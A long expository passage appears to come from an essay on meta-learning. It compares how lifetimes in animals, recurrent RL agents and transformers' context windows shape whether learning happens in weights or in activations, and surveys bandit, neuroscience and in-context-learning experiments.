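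The match was weaker near the boundary. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks there, with a lifetime of 100 pulls and conditions where learning was slightly better in theory. The networks differed only in their random starting points, yet some never tried the uncertain arm and others explored it by widely varying amounts. Near the boundary the two strategies earn almost the same, and strategies in between earn less because a few noisy pulls lose points without yielding a reliable estimate. A network that has stopped exploring would therefore have to get worse before it could get better, which gradient methods don't readily do. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

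Clearly different conditions led to clearly different behaviour, but near the boundary the outcome depended on chance, which limits what the argument can predict about any single network.

### The lifetime leaves its mark on the weights

A bandit task has no spatial layout, so Lange and Sprekeler repeated the test in a six-by-six grid with three hidden objects. The object with the smallest reward was in the same place in every episode. The one with the medium reward could be in any of 5 places, and the one with the largest in any of 11 along the far edges. None of the objects moved during an episode. Whenever the agent reached an object, it collected the reward and returned to its starting corner with its memory intact, so it could go back for more.

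Agents trained with short lifetimes repeatedly walked to the small, safe reward. Those with longer lifetimes first searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest lifetimes first searched for the large one. Only the number of steps in a life changed, while the range of possible worlds stayed the same. The adaptive agents also switched to a nearer object when too few steps remained to reach the distant one again, which may or may not require planning.

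Agents did worse when the test lifetime was longer or shorter than the training lifetime, and their performance fell further as the difference grew. An agent that had learned to settle for the safe reward in a short life kept doing so even when it had plenty of time to look for something better.

Duan and colleagues' maze experiments provide a milder example. They trained their agent on blocks of two episodes but tested it on blocks of five. Its successful runs averaged 39.1 steps in the second episode, then 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 in the next three. The agent kept using what it had learned beyond the length of its training lifetime, but it stopped improving and became slightly slower.

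When we use the argument from animals to predict how a deployed system will behave, the relevant lifetime is the one the system had in training. Lange and Sprekeler give the example of a robot that trains in simulation and must then adapt quickly to a physical body before it damages itself. Its designers would naturally train it with a short lifetime, but it would then tend to hard-code its behaviour or explore too little to find the best solution.

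The problem may be fixable. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports learned training objectives that account for how far an agent is through its lifetime. These objectives became more conservative as the lifetime went on, and they worked well at lifetime lengths outside the range used to develop them. But a lifetime in that work is a whole training run, so the result does not show that the same remedy would help a recurrent network within an episode.

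### Could the weights do the adapting?

The argument from animals assumes that the outer loop is too slow to follow changes in the environment. One reason to believe this for episodes is that a reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it and received the reward. If the algorithm updates the weights when the episode is over, the update comes too late to help in that episode. So if a good score depends on something the agent can discover only during the episode, the network has to use the discovery without help from the outer loop.

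However, the algorithm can instead update the weights after every observation, and then even an agent with no memory could in principle adapt during an episode through its weights. A recurrent network trained this way on many bandits would probably still learn to adapt through its hidden state. If so, the timing of the updates can't be the main reason that adaptation appears in the hidden state.

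One of the experiments by Wang and colleagues supports this. They adapted a classic study by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys chose repeatedly between two objects, one of which always hid food. With each new pair of objects, the monkeys' first choice was a guess, but with practice they learned to choose correctly from the second choice onwards. For the networks, an episode was up to ten choices between the same two pictures. An episode could last up to 3,600 steps, but the training algorithm processed experience 100 steps at a time, so the weights could change during an episode. The successful networks still learned to do what the monkeys did, and they did it with new pictures and frozen weights. Even with the best architecture and settings, only 43% of the random starting points led to top performance.

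The timing argument holds for a single step. Even the fastest update comes after the action, so the network must respond to its latest observation with its current weights. But this does not explain why information from earlier steps should end up in the hidden state, because the algorithm has already had the chance to store it in the weights.

A better explanation is that gradient updates are poorly suited to tracking temporary facts. To play a two-armed bandit well, an agent needs a running tally of how often each arm has produced a reward. A hidden state can hold this tally and change it by exactly as much as each result justifies. A gradient step moves the weights slightly in the direction that locally reduces the error, which may not be the direction that updates the tally. Larger steps would adapt faster, but then every lucky win would disturb what the network had learned from thousands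 of earlier episodes. The weights also wouldn't return to their earlier values when the next task began, so the agent would start each new life with the habits of the previous one.

Some methods avoid these problems and do adapt through the weights. In *model-agnostic meta-learning*, or MAML, the outer loop chooses only the starting weights. According to Beck and colleagues, the agent collects some episodes of experience on a new task and takes one or a few gradient steps from those weights. The outer loop then improves the starting weights according to how well the adjusted agent performs, and the next task begins from the starting weights again. Since the inner loop is an ordinary learning algorithm, it can, under certain conditions, learn even tasks unlike those in training, which is often difficult for recurrent agents. But it can adapt only after complete episodes, while a recurrent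 agent's hidden state changes at every step. The recurrent agent did better than MAML in Zheng and colleagues' grid worlds.

In MAML, the weights are part of the temporary state, and the next agent inherits only their starting values. The same is true of the four connections that changed during life in Kozielska and Weissing's simulated animals. The task block still corresponds to the lifetime, because the starting values stay fixed until the block ends and the adjusted weights are then discarded.

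## Where does the prefrontal cortex model put the lifetime?

Some neuroscientists think that part of the brain learns in much the same way as the recurrent agents of Duan and colleagues. In the best-known version of this idea, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and their colleagues at DeepMind argue that the brain's reward system trains the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, to become a learning system in its own right. This training is a slow kind of learning that produces a fast learner. It happens in the brain of a single animal, so the model is not an account of how evolution produced animals that learn.

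### The theory

Neurons connect at *synapses*, whose strengths correspond to the weights of an artificial network. According to the standard theory of reward learning, the chemical dopamine adjusts synapses by carrying a *reward prediction error*, which measures how much better or worse things went than the animal expected:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, Vₜ is the future reward the animal expects at that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a monkey presses a lever that gives a drop of juice half the time, with no later rewards. The monkey expects half a drop, so a full drop produces an error of +½ and no drop produces an error of −½. Positive errors strengthen the synapses that led to the action, and negative errors weaken them. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) traces the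 theory to 1997 recordings in which dopamine neurons fired in a similar pattern.

However, the activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex also keeps track of recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option. The brain therefore seemed to have two complete systems for learning from reward, one in its synapses and one in its activity, and it was unclear why it needed both.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson argue that dopamine gradually trains the prefrontal network's synapses until the network's activity carries out a second, faster learning algorithm. They assume that the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures it connects to work as a recurrent network, which receives information about recent actions and rewards. They also assume that dopamine can train this network's synapses and that the animal faces a series of related tasks.

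### What the simulations reproduced

To test the theory, Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning, froze the weights and compared the networks with published results from animals and people. The first demonstration reused the two-armed bandit network of 2016 and included a version in which the two arms' chances of reward always added up to one, so a loss on one arm was evidence for the other. A network trained on these linked arms found the better arm sooner than one trained on independent arms, so the inner algorithm had adapted to the structure of its tasks and was not just a faster copy of the outer one.

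Jensen rebuilt the bandit experiment and obtained similar behaviour, but only when training also rewarded the network for varying its actions. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's training included the same kind of bonus, although they describe their three assumptions as sufficient for a second learning algorithm to appear. They may also need to assume that something keeps the animal exploring.

Another simulation concerned *volatility*, or how often the chances of reward change. Psychologists often describe learning about an option's value V from a reward r as

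V ← V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, each result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that result, and if α is 0.5 it moves halfway. A high rate is useful when old results soon go out of date, but it makes the estimate jump about needlessly when conditions are steady. In an earlier experiment by Behrens and colleagues, people used higher rates when the chances of reward changed often.

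Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained a network on 40,000 episodes in which the volatility changed from time to time. They then tested it on episodes of 200 choices, in which the chances of reward stayed the same for one half and switched every 25 choices in the other. Like the people, the network learned faster in the volatile half. About 37% of its units tracked the volatility. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most closely, the network's learning rate fell, which suggests that these units helped set the rate.

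In this simulation, the training algorithm's learning rate was 0.00005, and the learning rates that the researchers estimated from the network's choices were orders of magnitude larger. The training algorithm's rate scales changes to the weights, while the estimated rates are values of α in the formula above, so they are different quantities. But the gap still illustrates how much the inner algorithm can differ from the one that produced it.

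The 2018 paper also has a new version of the Harlow task, with six choices between each pair of pictures, and successful networks again learned to do what the monkeys did. These networks did equally well when the unrewarded picture changed on every trial, so they weren't relying on a memory of which picture to avoid. However, only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance. The learning curves that resemble those of Harlow's monkeys are averages over these 14, so they only show how the network learns when training succeeds.

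Other simulations reproduced broad patterns in recordings from monkeys' prefrontal and dopamine neurons, and in the behaviour of rats in a two-step choice task that psychologists use to look for planning. Wang and Kurth-Nelson looked only for these broad patterns and made little attempt to fit their networks to the data. The range of results is more impressive because they didn't tune a separate mechanism for each one. But several mechanisms could produce the same broad pattern, and a simulation alone can't show which one the brain uses.

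### Both loops run inside one life

In this model the outer loop is dopamine changing the synapses of a living animal. Harlow's monkeys learned the strategy of guessing once and then sticking with the right object over many pairs of objects, rather than being born with it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained the volatility network on many conditions to imitate the experience people had gained before coming to the laboratory. A training run therefore corresponds to an animal's life, or a large part of it, and an episode corresponds to a block of trials with the same hidden facts, such as six choices between one pair of objects.

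Evolution is a third loop outside both of these:

| Loop | What it changes | Time it takes in animals | Counterpart in the 2018 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genes | Many generations | None: the researchers chose the network's design, learning rule and rewards |
| Learning through dopamine | Synapses | Much of a life | Changes to the weights over a training run |
| Learning through activity | Patterns of neural activity | One block of trials | Changes to the hidden state during an episode |

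*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020), a later review by the paper's first author, describes the same three levels. It suggests that evolution supplies knowledge that is useful almost everywhere, such as an intuitive grasp of physics. During life, a person learns how cities are generally laid out, and can then quickly find a particular restaurant in a new one. Wang also gives the example of *place cells*, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Animals are born with the tendency to form place cells, but the map these cells form of each place is learned.

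Two different stretches of time can fill the four roles of a lifetime in the model, depending on which outer loop is meant. An animal's whole life fills them when the outer loop is evolution, and a block of trials fills them when it is learning through dopamine. During a block, the synapses stay nearly fixed while the activity adapts, and the rewards from the block then influence how the synapses change.

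Applied to learning through dopamine, the argument from animals therefore predicts that fast learning will appear in neural activity if the hidden facts differ between blocks of trials but stay the same long enough within each block to be useful. Conditions don't have to differ between generations of monkeys. Harlow's task could have stayed the same for a thousand generations and still have trained each monkey to learn quickly about new objects.

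But a block doesn't match a lifetime exactly. Wang and Kurth-Nelson reset the network's hidden state at the start of every episode, but nothing resets a monkey's brain when the experimenter brings out new objects. The monkey must recognise that its old information no longer applies. Its synapses can also change during a block, whereas the researchers froze the network's weights during tests.

The comparison between a training run and a life is also only approximate. A monkey is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while artificial networks usually start with random weights. The networks in the Harlow simulation first had to learn to keep facing the screen and to look at the cross in its centre. Those that succeeded needed a median of 3,413 episodes to get past such difficulties, and some needed more than 29,000. Part of the training run therefore corresponds to a monkey's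 evolution and early development.

### Other writers choose a different pair of loops

Some researchers use the same vocabulary but compare the outer loop to evolution. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) compares the two loops of meta-learning to the roles of evolution and learning in human behaviour, using MAML, which trains a network's starting weights, as its example. *Evolving Reservoirs for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise compares the outer loop to evolution, and the inner loop to development. Its outer loop sets general properties of a recurrent network, and its inner loop is reinforcement learning using that network.

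These mappings don't contradict Wang and Kurth-Nelson's. There are three nested loops, so a method with only two can represent either the outer pair or the inner pair. If the method's inner loop changes weights, as in MAML, it naturally corresponds to changes in synapses, which leaves evolution as the outer loop. If the inner loop changes only activity, the weight changes outside it naturally correspond to learning during life. Problems arise when someone combines the evolutionary label from one kind of method with the experimental results from the other.

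### Separating synapses from activity in mice

Behaviour alone often can't show whether an animal is learning through its synapses or its activity. For example, rats choose a lever less often if experimenters block dopamine whenever that lever delivers food. The usual explanation is that the synapses favouring the lever become weaker. But Wang and Kurth-Nelson reproduced the effect in a network with frozen weights by altering a prediction error that the network received as an input. The altered signal changed the network's choices by giving it false information about the reward.

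Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, separated the two mechanisms more directly. Mice licked a spout on the left or right to get water. A drop was more likely to be added on one side than the other, for example with a 60% chance against 10%, and these chances changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many daily sessions, the mice became better at following the changes. The researchers also trained recurrent networks on the task, updating the weights only between sessions of 500 trials.

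The orbitofrontal cortex is a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Hattori and colleagues gave its neurons a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, a protein that helps synapses grow stronger. The inhibitor prevented new strengthening but left existing connections intact. In five mice, the light came on for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 training sessions. These mice performed about as well as five control mice in the first five sessions, but then fell behind and were still behind in the last ten.

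The researchers then tried the inhibitor on five other mice that were already experts. It made no detectable difference to how well they followed changes in reward. But silencing the orbitofrontal cortex before a choice largely removed the influence of past rewards on that choice. So strengthening synapses in this region helped the mice become better learners over weeks. Once they were skilled, their learning from one trial to the next depended on activity in the same region but did not detectably depend on further strengthening.

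This is the best biological evidence for the two inner loops, because the researchers intervened on both synapses and activity. It leaves several possibilities open:

- The inhibitor slowed improvement but didn't prevent it, so other brain regions or other kinds of synaptic change probably contributed.
- Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that forms of plasticity that don't need CaMKII, including very brief changes at synapses, could still support learning from trial to trial.
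- The inhibitor acted only in the orbitofrontal cortex. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's prefrontal network also includes the striatum, a deeper structure that receives a strong dopamine signal, and fast synaptic learning could be happening there.

Some of the running tally of rewards may be held outside the activity of the orbitofrontal cortex. After the researchers silenced this region for one choice, the influence of past rewards largely returned on the following trials. If the tally had existed only in the silenced activity, the mice should have had to build it up again. Hattori and colleagues suggest that other regions help to maintain and update values.

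The mice also differed from the networks in ways the model doesn't explain. A drop of water stayed at its spout until the mouse collected it, so a side became more likely to have water the longer the mouse ignored it. The networks learned to exploit this by switching sides more often, but the mice didn't. As training went on, the networks represented the difference in value between left and right more strongly, while the mice showed no significant increase. Hattori and colleagues say they didn't intend the network as an accurate model of the brain, so these differences don't refute the theory. But they show that mice and networks can have similar learning curves while solving the task differently.

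### Rats that learned a rule

Learning through activity can involve more than tracking recent rewards. In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) studied rats that had to discover how their own choices affected future rewards.

Four rats ran through a maze with three patches, each of which had two places to collect liquid food. The chance of food at each place was 20%, 50% or 80%. The rats first practised for one to two weeks without depletion. The researchers then introduced a depletion rule, under which the chance of food at a place fell each time a rat returned to it without leaving the patch, and recovered when the rat went to another patch. They changed which places were best from one session to the next but kept the rule the same. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials under this rule, typically in five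 sessions of around 300 trials a day.

At first the rats tended to stay in a patch until food became scarce. After several days they often left a good patch while it was still yielding food, briefly visited a poorer one and then returned. They went back even if the poorer patch had just given them food, which would be unlikely if they were just repeating choices that had recently yielded food. Sun and colleagues fitted a model to the choices, including a factor for how much the rat expected a patch to run down, where 1 means no depletion. The rats' estimated factor began near 1 and fell close to 0.8, the value the researchers had used.

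Throughout, the researchers recorded from 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex, another part of the prefrontal region. They used the activity to estimate each rat's *switch value*, roughly how attractive it was to leave the current patch for another. Early in training, the estimate fell when a rat entered a new patch and found food, as if the food were a reason to stay. Late in training, it rose after the same event, which fits a rat that expects the patch to run down. In three of the four rats, the estimate also fell more sharply when the rat entered a patch late in training than it had early on. The fall came before the rat found out whether there was food, so it couldn't be a response to the outcome.

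On average, individual neurons represented value about as strongly at the end of training as at the beginning. But the activity of the whole group developed differently over time, including in its response to rewards. This fits the theory, in which the outer loop changes how the network learns from a reward rather than simply strengthening particular actions.

However, Sun and colleagues didn't measure synapses or interfere with them, so the study can't show that synaptic change caused the new activity. They also didn't silence the neurons to test whether the rats needed them to use the rule. The switch values came from a model of the rats' choices, and the researchers excluded a fifth rat partly because the model fit poorly. With only four animals, the absence of an effect in one is a substantial exception. The study supports the idea that the prefrontal cortex changes how it learns as an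 animal gains experience, but it is much weaker evidence than the mouse experiments about how that change happens.

### The role of dopamine

Neither study manipulated dopamine, so neither tests Wang and Kurth-Nelson's claim that dopamine is the signal that trains the prefrontal network. Jensen reports that artificially stimulating dopamine neurons can strongly drive learning, which supports the standard theory. However, Jensen also reports that several studies have challenged the idea that dopamine carries only a reward prediction error. Some theories now treat dopamine as a more general error signal that also concerns movement or how noticeable an event is.

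Jensen also describes training the network through prediction. An animal that learned by predicting what it will see or feel next would have much more to learn from than occasional rewards. Artificial agents that make such predictions as well as pursuing reward develop internal representations more like those in brains. If prediction did most of the training, the prefrontal cortex could still learn quickly through its activity, and the outer loop would still run during life, but it would no longer be driven mainly by reward.

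Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed an experiment that disrupts brief dopamine signals while an animal is first learning a type of task. If they are right, this should interfere with the more sophisticated behaviour that the prefrontal cortex later produces. Blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex is a related test, but it would slow learning whether dopamine or another signal normally guides changes in the synapses.

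### Why the model is not a case of evolution producing a learner

The argument from animals needs evidence that natural selection favours learning when surroundings change too fast for genes to adapt. The 2018 model does not provide this evidence, because it contains no genes, offspring or selection among animals. Its designers supplied everything that evolution would have had to provide, including the recurrent connections, the learning rule and the definition of reward. The model suggests that a brain with these features can train part of itself to learn faster, but it doesn't explain why animals have such brains.

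A defender of the argument could reply that evolution and dopamine are both slow processes that preserve what succeeds, so a result about one should carry over to the other. This is reasonable only as a claim about outer loops in general. The simulations show that a slow process guided by reward can produce a fast learner, but they show it for reinforcement learning on a network's weights. That is the machine-learning result the argument was meant to predict from biology, so citing the simulations as evidence about evolution too would count the same result twice.

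Simulated evolution can produce a learner of this kind, as Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, found with a model that includes all three loops. Each simulated animal is a network of 70 neurons, and each of its connections has the strength

w + πp

The innate strength w and the innate plasticity π come from the genome and stay fixed for life. The learned part p starts at zero and changes after each trial according to the reward. A connection with π equal to zero is therefore hard-coded, while one with a large π depends heavily on experience.

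An animal lives for 400 trials of a single task. In each trial it sees two signals in turn and must answer a question about the pair, such as whether they match. It has to hold the first signal briefly in its neural activity and learn through its connections what the task requires. Evolution adjusts w and π over 1,000 generations, according to how well the animals perform. Networks with random innate connections learned little during life. After evolution they could learn the matching task, even though the 14 tasks they evolved on included neither that task nor its mirror image.

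The tasks varied between lives and stayed the same within each life, the conditions that most favour learning in the beetle calculation. The scoring also helped, because only the last 100 trials of a life counted. An animal could make any number of early mistakes without having fewer descendants, whereas a real animal that feeds badly while young may not survive to reproduce. Miconi also designed the basic learning rule by hand and left evolution to set the innate connections and the plasticity of each one.

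Miconi used evolution for the outermost loop because a life lasted 20,000 time steps, and calculating gradients through so many steps seemed unfeasible. With shorter lives, gradient descent might have done the same job, and the loop would still have corresponded to evolution in nature. A loop's natural counterpart depends on which settings the loop changes and how long they stay fixed, whatever algorithm the programmer uses. By that standard, the training algorithm in the 2018 model corresponds to learning during life, because it changes synapses throughout one animal's life.

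## What does the argument predict if a lifetime is a context window?

A language model also has weights that change slowly and activations that change quickly, so we can look for its lifetime in the same way. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict existing text, which the trainers divide into sequences that fit the context window. At each point in a sequence, the model gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Its error at that point, or *loss*, is high if it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Gradient descent then updates the weights to reduce this loss.

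### How well a context fits the four roles

A sequence fills three of the roles easily. The weights stay the same while the model processes it. The activations adapt, because most language models are *transformers*, networks that keep activations for every earlier token in the context and draw on them for each new prediction. When the next sequence begins, those activations are gone. (This is the usual case. It leaves aside tasks that run across several contexts and models that update their weights while reading.)

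The scoring fits less well. The update does depend on success over the whole sequence, since the trainers add up the losses at all T tokens:

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

But the text does not depend on the model's predictions. Even if the model predicts the fifth token badly, it receives the real fifth token before predicting the sixth. Each loss therefore depends only on the text so far and the prediction at that point. A model with enough capacity does best by predicting each token separately as accurately as it can.

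An agent can give up reward to gain information, as Wang and colleagues' agent did when it pulled the informative arm first. In pretraining, a worse prediction never gives the model better information, so the loss does not reward exploring or acting for a later benefit.

Pretraining can still reward preparation. Later predictions draw on activations from earlier tokens, so gradient descent adjusts how the model processes those tokens so that it stores information useful for those predictions. A model that reads a detective story will have a lower loss at the end if it has kept track of who had the key, but it can't question a suspect to find out more.

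A pretrained model may also write as if it were exploring. If people in the training text often run a test before drawing a conclusion, predicting the text accurately requires predicting the test. The model can reproduce this behaviour even though its training never depended on whether it gained information from the test.

Exploring was not worthwhile for Lange and Sprekeler's agents if their lives were short. A language model receives its evidence whatever it does, so a short context is not a reason to ignore that evidence. If in-context learning has a disadvantage, it must be the capacity the network needs or the difficulty of learning the ability by gradient descent.

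If a lifetime corresponds to a context window, the argument from animals makes two predictions. Pretraining should produce in-context learning when contexts differ from one another but the beginning of each helps predict the rest. When the same questions recur with the same answers across contexts, pretraining should lead the model to memorise the answers, which researchers call *in-weights learning*.

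### Rare items that come in clusters

An early experiment bears on both predictions. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. The characters came from a collection of 1,623 kinds, or *classes*, and each class normally kept the same label throughout training.

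In some sequences, called *bursty*, the class of the ninth image also appeared three times among the first eight. The model could then copy the label from the context or use the label it had learned earlier in training. In the other sequences, the images were chosen at random, so copying would rarely work.

The researchers then tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model four examples of each of two new classes, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so a guess would be right half the time. To test memory, they used familiar classes but left the ninth image's class out of the first eight images.

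As the share of bursty sequences rose, in-context learning became stronger and memory for labels became weaker. The same happened when the researchers kept the share at 90% and increased the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and again when they rotated and flipped the images to reach 12,800 classes. In-context learning also became stronger when each class had several possible labels but only one within each sequence.

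The experiment with several labels is closest to the animal case, because the right answer differed between contexts but stayed the same within each. The effect of the number of classes is more surprising, since those labels never changed. But the outer loop can store a constant fact in the weights only if the fact comes up often enough, and with 1,600 classes each one is rare. The second prediction should therefore be about how often the same content recurs, since even a stable world can present something unfamiliar in almost every context.

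Chan and colleagues made the frequency of each class proportional to 1/x, where x is its rank, so the most common class appeared ten times as often as the tenth. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern. A single model remembered the labels of the ten most common classes and also learned from context. When all classes were equally frequent, it learned from context but did not remember the labels, and when the frequencies were much more unequal, it lost its ability to learn from context. One network can therefore fulfil both predictions, for different parts of its input.

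The design of the network also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the test of in-context learning. The recurrent agents of Wang and colleagues learned within an episode, but they could not have memorised which arm of a new bandit was better. The networks in this experiment could store the answers in their weights, and the right pattern of variation was not enough to make the recurrent ones use the context.

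### From remembering tasks to learning new ones

A model that uses its context may only be working out which familiar task it faces. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) distinguished this from learning a new task. They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way and shuffled the labels of the ten digits. The task stayed the same throughout a sequence, and the training loss included the prediction for every image in the sequence.

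As the number of training tasks grew, the transformers went through three stages:

| What the model does | First answer on a familiar task | After more examples of a familiar task | After more examples of a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises tasks | Good | No better | No better |
| Recognises tasks | Poor | Better | No better |
| Learns in general | Poor | Better | Better |

A memorising model could answer at once because it could tell from the scrambled image which task it came from. General learning needed at least 8,192 tasks. After 99 examples, a model trained only on digits correctly labelled 73.7% of new digits and 62.2% of pictures of clothing, where guessing would give 10%. Its learning generalised less well to small colour photographs, of which it labelled 19.4% correctly.

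More variety also made training harder. The loss often stayed nearly flat for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one run, before suddenly dropping. This flat stretch grew longer with more tasks, and some models were still on it when training ended at 50,000 steps. Using the same labelling for part of each batch removed the flat stretch by giving the model something easy to memorise first. So a more varied world may favour a learner but also make one harder for gradient descent to reach.

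Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used tasks simple enough to compare a transformer with the best possible strategies. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model saw inputs x, also lists of eight numbers, with outputs

y = w·x + noise

where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A sequence contained up to 16 such pairs from a single task, and at each one the model had to predict y from x and the earlier pairs. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks before training began. They usually trained on 128 million sequences, so each of 64 tasks would come up about two million times, but each of 32,768 tasks only about 3,900 times.

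If a model knows that the task must be one of these M, its best strategy is to average them, giving each task i a weight proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the task's total squared error on the pairs so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. If there are two possible tasks with errors of 0.5 and 1.5, they get weights of about 88% and 12%. If the task could instead be any list of eight numbers, the best strategy is *ridge regression*. This fits a new w to the examples and pulls it towards zero, much as the biologist in the example from Binz and colleagues adjusted the estimate for a new insect towards the average species.

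With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the averaging strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training for longer or on larger batches, without adding tasks, depended on how many tasks there were. With 16,384 or fewer, the extra training generally moved the model towards the averaging strategy. With 32,768 or more, it moved the model closer to ridge regression, which made it better at new tasks. For a smaller network, the effect switched between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

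Both strategies depend on the examples, so neither is hard-coded. A model that uses the averaging strategy is like a beetle that inherits knowledge of two kinds of wood and finds out which one it is in, while a model that uses ridge regression is like a beetle that can learn about a new fungus. The argument from animals predicts that a model will use its context in both cases, but it doesn't predict where the model should switch between them.

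In the experiments with many tasks, the averaging strategy would still have given a lower training loss than the one the transformer used. An argument based only on the idea that training preserves whatever scores best would therefore predict the wrong strategy. It needs a further assumption, for example that gradient descent finds simple strategies more easily. Consistent with this, adding *weight decay*, which keeps the weights small, made the change happen at a smaller number of tasks.

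### In-context learning that fades

The animal argument predicts which strategy should win, but a network can use different strategies at different stages of training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with handwritten characters for up to 50 million training steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier work. Every sequence was bursty, so copying from the context always gave the right label.

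In-context learning appeared and then slowly disappeared, while memory for the labels improved and the training loss kept falling. Developers who watched only the loss would have seen no sign of the change. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the images with a language model's numerical representations of words.

With 12,800 classes instead of 1,600, in-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more gradually. Frequencies proportional to 1/x delayed the peak considerably and slowed the decline. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect.

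The most effective remedy was *L2 regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. At moderate strengths it seemed to stop the fading, at least until training ended, but the models then remembered few or no labels. This suggests that copying from the context needs smaller weights than storing thousands of labels.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the two abilities compete for limited space in the network's activations. This would explain why one declines as the other grows, but not why memory is the one that grows. They also suggest that a transformer never matches an image to its earlier examples perfectly, because it always mixes in a little information from the rest of the context. Using remembered labels could then give a slightly lower loss even when both methods choose the right label. They did not test this explanation or train any large language models. Rare words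 and uneven frequencies may delay fading in such models, but the experiments can't show by how much.

### An account of when each strategy wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues try to predict both the effect of task variety and the fading in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They studied transformers on linear regression, image-like classification and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They compared each network with a *memorising* strategy, which assumes the task is one of those in training, and a *generalising* strategy, which assumes it could be any task of the same type.

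Their formula weighs the advantage of memorising against its complexity:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the amount of training so far. ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising than with the other strategy, and C is a penalty for the extra complexity of storing every task. The constants γ and α describe how quickly the evidence from training accumulates. The network's predictions are a mixture of the two strategies, which have equal weight when η is zero. When η is 3, memorising has about 95% of the weight. To estimate each strategy's complexity, the researchers compressed its code and data with several ordinary compression programs and used the size of the smallest file.

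Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the lower loss from memorising matters more, and in-context learning of new tasks fades. The time at which the two strategies are equal is

N* = (C/γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

More tasks mean a larger C, because there is more to store, and a smaller ΔL, because the known tasks come to resemble the full range of possible ones. N* can therefore grow quickly. In an invented example where α is ½, the power is 2. If doubling the number of tasks doubled C and halved ΔL, the fraction would become four times as large and fading would take sixteen times as long.

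The researchers fitted only three constants in each setting and then predicted the networks' outputs under other amounts of training and numbers of tasks. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in the regression outputs on average, and did similarly well in the other two settings. This is strong evidence for the trade-off in small networks with two clear strategies. But the formula covers only sequences from the training tasks, and the researchers leave new tasks for later work.

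Wurgaft and colleagues also differ from Raventós and colleagues on what happens when there are very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found no return to memorising above their threshold, even when they trained the smaller network for two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising in the urn task, even with many tasks. The two results may be compatible, because in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula N* can become longer than any practical training run, and it approaches infinity as the two strategies' predictions become nearly the same. A threshold in an experiment may therefore mark the point where the drift towards memorising becomes too slow to see.

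On this account, the prediction from the argument from animals depends on how much training has taken place and how much information the inherited answers would take up, as well as on the speed of change. The effect of the amount of information also depends on the network. Networks with wider internal layers memorised more, apparently because complexity was less of an obstacle for them. The training text alone is therefore not enough to predict in-context learning.

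### Fading and genetic assimilation

Fading resembles *genetic assimilation*, in which a trait that first appears in response to the environment becomes fixed in the genes. The biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some of them to develop wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred from these flies, and eventually their descendants developed such wings without the heat. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compare this to a model that at first needs its prompt and later answers from its weights.

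The comparison fits the experiment of Singh and colleagues in one important way, which is that the labels stayed the same in every context, so memory could eventually provide everything that flexibility gave the model. In a model of biological evolution, *The forces at hand* (2026) derives a benefit of flexibility that is proportional to the rate of environmental change, and so is zero if the environment never changes. In that case, selection removes flexibility if it has any disadvantage.

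But it is unclear what disadvantage learning from context would have in a transformer. An animal has to grow and feed the nervous system it learns with, whereas a transformer uses the same amount of computation whether it copies a label or remembers it. Imperfect matching could be a disadvantage, if Singh and colleagues are right about it. The account of Wurgaft and colleagues doesn't require learning to have any upkeep, since memorising prevails because it predicts the familiar tasks better.

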